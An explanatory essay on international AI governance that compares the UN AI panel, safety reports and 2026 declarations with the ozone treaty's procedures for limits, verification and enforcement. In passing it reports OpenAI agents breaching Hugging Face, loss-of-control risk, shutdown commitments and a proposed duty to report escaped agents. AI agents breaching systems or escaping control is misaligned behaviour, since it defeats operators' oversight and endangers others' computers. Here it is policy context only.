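The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve as individuals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. *AI explained*, from United Nations in India, describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the two votes against.

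The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas, from security to child safety. In it, the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's next annual report will go to a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. Neither dialogue can make binding decisions, and Ressa said in an interview with UN News (2026) that the question was whether member states would act.

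The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, warns that bodies like the UN's AI panel have to balance scientific credibility and political legitimacy. The AI panel favours scientific credibility, since governments do not approve its text line by line, which lets it work much faster than the climate panel. On 21 September it released a brief on the OpenAI agents that had breached Hugging Face, only about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control such systems.

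Without government approval, the panel's authority depends even more on its members' independence. Four days after the brief came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. Such ties do not make the findings wrong, but a body whose only power is its reputation has a strong reason to disclose them itself before they are reported in the press.

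### Other international efforts on AI

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI but does not recommend policies. FoxxeLabs' *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 29 nations and more than 100 experts behind the second edition. Because the report and the UN panel share a chair and much of their evidence, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it may appear.

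In September 2026, a group of governments asked for more than reports. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, and the number of countries had reached 21 by the next day. They called on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", so its response to a dangerous model would be to call a meeting. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

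Britain, France and Japan did sign a later statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November, along with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to set up ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish test results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Google, the Chinese developers and the American and Chinese governments did not sign it.

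| Body or agreement | What it produces | What governments must do next |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | Annual reports and short briefs | Nothing, though they discuss the annual report |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews of research | Nothing |
| Climate panel | Reports with summaries that governments approve | Nothing |
| September 2026 call | A request for testing and a possible new institution | Nothing |
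| Paris Declaration | Joint promises | Keep them, with no penalty for failing |
| Ozone technology panel | Advice on limits and exemptions | Vote on each exemption, or the ban applies |
| Meeting of the ozone treaty's members | Binding adjustments | Obey or leave the treaty |
| Atomic authority (proposed in 1946) | Direct control of mines and plants | Obey, with no veto over punishment |

### What an ozone-style procedure for AI would need

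An AI treaty could start by listing the activities it controls, such as training runs above a certain size and the release of models that fail agreed tests. An expert panel would review the limits, and the treaty's members could then vote to change them.

National law would have to recognise these votes. When the US Congress wrote the ozone treaty into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it accepted adjustments to the treaty in advance. But in 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce decisions by the treaty's members on methyl bromide exemptions, partly because it doubted that an international body could make law for the United States. An AI treaty would need to state which later decisions bind its members, and Congress would need to accept them explicitly.

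The ozone timetable would also be too slow for AI. Because members had to receive proposals six months before meeting, the 1995 adjustments took at least fourteen months to go from proposal to law. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, developers would need only about 30 per cent as much after fourteen months (0.5^(14/8) ≈ 0.30). A computing limit that was right when proposed would miss many dangerous models by the time it took effect. The treaty could make the limit fall automatically each year. It could also let the expert panel lower the limit at once unless most members objected within thirty days. Governments would probably resist this second rule because it would give the experts real decision power.

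The Montreal Protocol took effect only after it had been joined by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If an AI treaty similarly required members to hold two-thirds of that computing power, it could not take effect without the United States.

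Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries that buy their chips and models from members. They would work less well against China, because the United States already limits sales of advanced chips to it and treaty members would have little more to threaten. Offering China chips in return for accepting inspections might work better, much as the ozone fund paid developing countries to switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. The countries behind the September call could refuse to let untested models into their markets. American developers would lose sales, but they could still train such models and use them in the United States.

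The treaty would also need a way to catch cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that the level of a banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Training an AI model leaves no trace in the air, so inspectors would have to track chips and electricity and be able to enter data centres.

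### Open models and the rivalry between the United States and China

Openly released models would be harder to control than CFCs, because published weights cannot be recalled and an import ban would not stop people from downloading them. A treaty would have to control publication in every country with a capable developer.

The best models with published weights are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. If China stayed outside the treaty, members could therefore delay public access to a dangerous ability by only about that long. That delay would still be valuable if companies used it to repair vulnerable software.

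The Paris Declaration acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from open models, but it also seeks to preserve the benefits of publishing them. An essential-use test could try to address both concerns. A developer would have to show that researchers needed the weights of a frontier model and could not manage with an older model or supervised access. But unlike Russia's exemption, an exemption for published weights could not expire after a year.

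The rivalry between the United States and China looks more like the US-Soviet rivalry during the 1946 talks on atomic weapons than the conditions that led to the 1987 agreement to limit CFCs. China has reason to refuse a limit that would keep it behind, and the United States would worry that China was cheating. DuPont soon had CFC substitutes that it could sell at a higher profit, but no AI developer has a safer product that it could sell that way. That could change if large customers insisted on tested models, because the biggest developers could meet a strict standard more easily than their competitors.

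The two countries have occasionally reached narrow agreements. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, said he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The two countries could start with a modest duty to report escaped agents to a joint technical panel, because an agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in the other. The ozone treaty also began with modest limits, but its members had agreed from the start on how to tighten them.
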